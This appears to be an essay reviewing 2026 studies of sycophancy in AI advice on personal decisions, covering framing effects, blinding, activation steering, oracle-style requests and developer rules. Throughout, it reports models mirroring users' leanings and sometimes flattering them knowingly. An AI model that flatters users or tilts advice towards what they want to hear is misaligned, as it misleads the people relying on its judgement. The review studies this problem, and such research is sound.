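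Telling models to be objective did no better in *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took two-option decisions, including moral dilemmas and Supreme Court cases, and reworded them to favour the option a model had not chosen, without changing the facts. Three small open models changed 22–32% of their decisions. They also changed roughly 11–23% when the rewording had no slant, so some of the changes were ordinary instability. When the researchers told the models to evaluate each case objectively, the rate under slanted wording rose to 51–53%. Unrelated answers to a two-option question would differ about as often, so the instruction may have made the models erratic rather than more easily swayed by the wording.

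Both experiments scored single answers, so they can't show whether an instruction in a user's first message still has any effect forty messages later. There is some reason to doubt that it does. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) examined eight transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from people who had suffered severe psychological harm during conversations with chatbots. Three models estimated what the user wanted at different points. As the conversations went on, estimates that the user wanted things like emotional support and company rose for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell for Llama. These were extreme cases, but similar patterns appeared in 180 simulated conversations. A user who wants neutral advice late in a long chat may need to do more than repeat her request.

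### Hiding the leaning

One can withhold information from a model instead of asking the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side", and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. The copy could not favour the user because the new labels didn't show which side was the user's. They then showed the copy's verdict to the original model, which had been told which side was the user's.

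GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Some bias remained, though much less than under any of the instructions alone. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the blinded verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The gap could also mean only that the labels kept influencing the model after it saw the blinded verdict. Either way, the assistant that knows the user's leaning shouldn't give the final verdict. If blinded copies fill in the cells of a consequence table, the software should add up their scores directly.

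Blinding is harder in a choice between jobs than in a dispute. When both accounts of a dispute are given, swapping two labels is enough to hide which side is the user's. In a job choice, the user's leaning can show throughout her message. She might write three paragraphs about the startup and one line about her present job. Someone has to rewrite the message as a neutral list of facts, and models aren't yet reliable at this. When the two models could call a blinded copy themselves, they rarely did so in the disputes, and often left out information the copy needed. In the decisions about people, GPT-4.1 was supposed to remove gender from the prompts but left gendered pronouns in 18–33% of them.

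Rewriting can also remove too much. The user's remark that she wants to build something from nothing shows which job she hopes for, but it is also one of her objectives. The assistant should agree on a list of objectives with her before removing signs of her preference. She could check the neutral version before the assistant gives it to any copy.

### A workflow tested in pieces

Together with the earlier findings, this suggests a procedure that doesn't rely on the assistant to avoid mirroring on its own. Simon and Siebert found that a detailed prompt barely improved a model's list of objectives, so it makes sense to build the order of the steps into the software.

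| Step | What researchers have tested | What they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| The user lists her objectives before discussing options | People who start from someone else's examples miss more objectives | Whether this reduces mirroring by an assistant |
| She sets the weights before seeing any scores | People's weights shift towards the job they choose | Whether weights set earlier lead to better choices |
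| Blinded copies score one objective at a time | Blinding reduced bias in disputes, and separate requests reduced halo in essay marking | Either method on a consequence table |
| Code calculates the totals | Software removes arithmetic slips | Whether users check that it has the right weights |

The second step seems impossible at first, because nobody can set swing weights without knowing the gap between the best and worst options. The assistant could give the ranges without naming the jobs, by asking about "a salary between 80,000 and 110,000", but this user would still recognise the startup's offer.

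She could instead set her exchange rates before she starts looking for a job. Suppose she valued a free evening each week at about 6,560 a year, and ten percentage points of job security at about 4,690. If those rates hold across the whole range, code can apply them to any offer. Compared with staying, the startup pays 30,000 more, but she would lose four free evenings a week (26,250) and 40 points of security (18,750), so it is worth 15,000 a year less to her. The larger firm pays 15,000 more, and what she would give up is worth 11,250, so it is worth 3,750 a year more. The ranking is the same as in her original table, but she would have set the rates before she could get excited about the startup.

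Naming prices has its own bias, as the casino players showed, so the assistant should check a few of the rates by asking her to choose between complete jobs. Blinding the model keeps the assistant from adding to her own leaning, but it can't protect her from that leaning.

### Changing what the model assumes about its user

A stronger intervention changes the model's internal workings. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues suspected that models flatter people partly because they interpret requests for advice as requests for reassurance. They showed several models messages from people seeking personal advice or describing conflicts, and asked for the three most likely descriptions of the writer. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of the responses.

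They then had models rate nine such assumptions from 0 to 1, including how much the user wanted emotional support and how likely she was to be right. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models. By steering activations with the probes' patterns, they could strengthen or weaken an assumption without retraining the model.

Weakening the assistant's assumption that the user wanted support made its replies less validating and less evasive. Steering directly against sycophancy worked about as well, but at worst it cut quality scores from an automated judge by more than half, compared with about 10% for steering the assumptions.

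Two results are less encouraging for decision advice. The steering had only a small effect on whether a model accepted the user's framing, so a less flattering assistant might still treat the choice as "stay or join" and never mention a third employer. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity also made replies more evasive, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had expected.

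Having a model state its assumptions can also backfire. When the models wrote down their ratings before replying, their replies could become more sycophantic. Stating an assumption may help only if someone can correct it, and the researchers suggest letting users see and overrule the assumptions. If the assistant wrote that the user seemed to want encouragement to leave, she could answer that she wanted to know which job suited her. Nobody has tested this on decisions. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their weights more accurately, which may help in a similar way, since a user can dispute a weight only if she knows what it is.

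Assumptions about the user probably explain only part of sycophancy. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers gave copies of a model different descriptions of the people who use AI. On 300 requests for advice, the original assumed the user was seeking validation in 27% of cases and the copies in 10–17%. The model's stated assumptions correlated only modestly with how validating its replies were (0.31 for the original), and the correlation disappeared in the copy given an antisocial description.

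The assumption isn't always wrong, either. Cheng and colleagues asked one group what kind of help they would expect if they put a set of questions to an AI, and asked another group what the writer of those questions was seeking from a person. For questions phrased to invite reassurance, 94% of answers in the human version were emotional support or validation, compared with 58% in the AI version. The researchers argue that models fail to allow for this difference. But 58% is still a majority, and the two groups answered differently worded survey questions.

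In another steering method, Hwang and colleagues told each model to let its core values guide its judgement, pushed its activations towards a pattern linked to its own account of those values, and removed patterns linked to urgency and vivid description. The share of decisions that changed with the slanted wording fell from 22–32% to 13–21%. Steadier judgement would be useful in a judge, but the method could have a drawback in an adviser because it ties decisions to the model's values and not the user's.

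### When people want a verdict

Mirroring also depends on what people ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies people who turn to models for judgements and decisions on personal questions that have no agreed answer. It contrasts four such uses with alternatives that leave the judgement to the user.

| Task | The model as oracle | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter, who says what a situation means | Contextualiser, who offers several readings |
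| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator, who gives a verdict | Deliberator, who sets out the considerations |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker, who picks a course of action | Strategist, who maps out options and consequences |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer, who writes the message | Editor, who improves the user's draft |

A user who asks "Should I join the startup?" wants a decision-maker. If she asks what her options are and where each might lead, she wants a strategist, whose work is close to an analyst's.

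The researchers had a language model classify messages from two public collections of chats. About 45% of the personal requests about choosing what to do asked for a decision, and the rest asked for strategy. More than 90% of requests for the first two tasks in the table treated the model as an oracle. The researchers also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among these people's personal questions, the odds that a message sought an oracle rose by about 40% a year, which would raise a 50% share to 58% in a year. Requests for decisions became more common, while requests for strategy became less common. However, oracle requests stayed at about the same share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. In the larger public collection, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly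 between April 2023 and May 2024.

The donors didn't know their own habits well. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Decision-maker was the most common use in the data but came third in the donors' own rankings. After seeing a report on their messages, 35 expressed surprise and some were uncomfortable. "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" one asked. Asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would use AI less as an oracle. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they wanted to, while 25 thought their use was about right.

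The report may have encouraged some of this regret by labelling the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since the first sounds less flattering. The donors were also regular users willing to upload their chats, and nobody checked whether they changed their habits. Their answers about what they wanted from an assistant are more persuasive. Only six leaned towards being told what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance.

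### Does a sycophantic assistant make people ask for verdicts?

Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 Americans used a sycophantic, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. People sought an oracle in 5.4% of their messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% of those to the challenging one, which contradicted them, compared with 4.4% for the balanced one. The higher rate was therefore not specific to sycophancy. Perhaps people ask for a verdict more often when an assistant keeps taking sides. The effect was small and did not grow over the three weeks.

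In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with a partner described as either an AI or a person. They looked to their partner as an oracle in 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of messages to the "person". Both partners were language models, but the "person" had instructions to act like a human participant, so the difference may be partly due to how it wrote and not only to what people believed it was.

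### Teaching models to hold back

The same researchers tried to make models give fewer verdicts. In one method, they added a sentence about the user's goal to each message. When the sentence stated that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone, all the models gave fewer verdicts, and when it stated that the user wanted a fast answer, they gave more. The researchers also let each model choose the user's most likely goal before replying. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "fast answer" 47–58% of the time, while the four small open models chose it at most 8% of the time.

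Instructions seem to control the form of a reply better than they control what influences it. A model can easily leave out a verdict when asked, but it has much more trouble giving the verdict it would have given without knowing the user's leaning. The finding that instructions fail applies to the second kind of request.

The second method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to write the preferred one. The researchers took 6,821 personal requests that had received a verdict and paired each original reply with a new one that supported the user's own thinking. Training the four open models on these pairs reduced verdicts about as much as prompting did.

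The models that cut verdicts the most also got the lowest quality scores from an automated judge, partly because the judge marked them down for asking clarifying questions. People who were asked which reply they preferred chose the trained model's 46% of the time. When others were asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the trained model's 53% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. The researchers did not test whether the training changed how people used the models or what they decided.

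An assistant can also give fewer verdicts without mirroring less. If it leaves the decision to the user but lists only considerations that favour the startup, it would still get a perfect score on this measure. The measure would also probably count "on your weights, the larger firm comes first" as a verdict, although Witteman and colleagues' direct comparisons suggest that people do better when an exercise shows them which option fits their values. Training only against verdicts could therefore produce an assistant that sounds like a strategist but still follows the user's leaning.

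### What developers ask of their own models

Developers publish rules that bear on personal advice. OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the February 2025 version, whose rules Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should avoid sycophancy, assume an objective point of view, state their assumptions and, where appropriate, ask clarifying questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "I have to choose between these two jobs" could be such a premise.

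An assistant that followed these rules would avoid the worst mirroring, but it could still fail to ask what the user would give up for a free evening, because a ban on sycophancy doesn't include a method for weighing options.

OpenAI also wants models to follow users' instructions within limits set by the company and developers, even when some people might disagree with the result. It justifies this by the value it places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom. By that reasoning, a user who wants a quick opinion should usually get one.

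*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude not to be sycophantic, to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. The last two can conflict. If the user asks only for help with her resignation letter, respect for her decision is a reason to write it, but concern for her long-term interests is a reason to ask whether she has thought about her evenings. Claude could write the letter and add the question.

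Published rules show what a company intends, not how its models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems towards, and describe a set of tests for how closely models follow it. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann checked still favoured the user's leaning in the considerations it raised, so the rules haven't yet ended mirroring.

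### A mirror of society

Researchers who see mirroring as a problem disagree about what should replace it. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider questions about what someone ought to do that have no correct answer. They argue that the main harm an assistant can do with such questions is to reduce the user's agency by steering her to a conclusion instead of helping her form her own. They propose simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), in which the model picks a relevant population, asks simulations of individual members for their judgements, and combines these into a reply. The model also shows whom it consulted and how representative the reply is, and the user may be able to change the population.

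Consulting a simulation of everyone would be too slow, so the system has to pick a few who can represent the rest. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, borrow a standard of fairness from the theory of elections. With n simulated people and room for k answers, a group S has a claim to ℓ of them if

|S| ≥ ℓn / k

With 1,000 simulated people and ten answers, a group of 300 who think alike is entitled to three of them. If everyone in that group would rate some omitted answer 7 or higher, at least three of the chosen answers must be rated 7 or higher by someone in the group.

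The basic version of their method chooses answers by giving every simulated person an equal budget and each answer a price of n/k, here the combined budgets of 100 people. It first counts only the answers people rate most highly, then gradually lowers the rating threshold. It selects an answer as soon as the people who rate it above the threshold can pay for it between them. A faster version, which picks the people before they answer, met the standard more often than two simpler methods did, both on political questions and on conflicts from the Reddit advice forum. The tests used the full pool of simulations for comparison, not real people, and Kraiczy and colleagues left merging the answers for later work.

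Simulations may also be wrong about the people they stand for. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) warns that simulation outputs are hard to validate. The paper is about government, but a user reading a simulation of what "people in your field" think about startups would also find it hard to check.

SAGE seems better suited to questions such as whether someone owes a sister an apology than to a choice of job. Other people's judgements can show the user that her view of the quarrel is unusual, but not how much she values her evenings. In the transplant study, even fairly similar people gave the same objective very different weights. A range of opinions also can't settle how likely the startup is to survive, which depends on facts about the company. SAGE could still help with the job choice by suggesting objectives she has missed, provided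 she writes her own list first.

### Well-being, and the right to a quick answer

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say assistants should push back more. They argue that training on immediate approval can't produce good advice about relationships or hard decisions, because what people want to hear often differs from what is good for them. They call on companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would choose between a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them and a coach who challenges them.

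Companies would need a new training signal to move assistants from mirroring to analysis. The cheapest option is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive option is to use a model that predicts how things will turn out from part of a conversation. The most expensive is to follow up with people and favour the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

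Reports of regret are a doubtful guide for training an assistant to help with big decisions, because regret is a poor measure of how well someone chose. If people who stay in secure jobs report less regret, a model trained on their reports might learn to recommend secure jobs to everyone.

Anderson and colleagues take the charge of paternalism seriously and argue that people should choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the assistant disagrees, and be able to overrule it. They accept that defaults and labels would still steer people. Another difficulty is that the donors knew little about their own habits, and someone who doesn't realise how often she asks for verdicts has little reason to switch on a coach.

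A simpler objection to all these plans is that the user may not have time for them. Someone with ten minutes before a phone call may want an opinion, not a list of objectives or a survey of society. She is an adult making a decision about her own job, and asking her for 40 comparisons would be an imposition. An assistant that answers all her questions with more questions can be as unhelpful as one that flatters her.

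This objection is a good argument against compulsory procedure but a much weaker one against blinding. Hiding the user's leaning from the part of the system that compares the jobs only makes her wait slightly longer. She can still ask for encouragement, and some people will. But if she asks which job is better, she presumably doesn't want the answer to depend on her mood when she wrote. A quick reply could also name the one trade-off that would reverse its recommendation.
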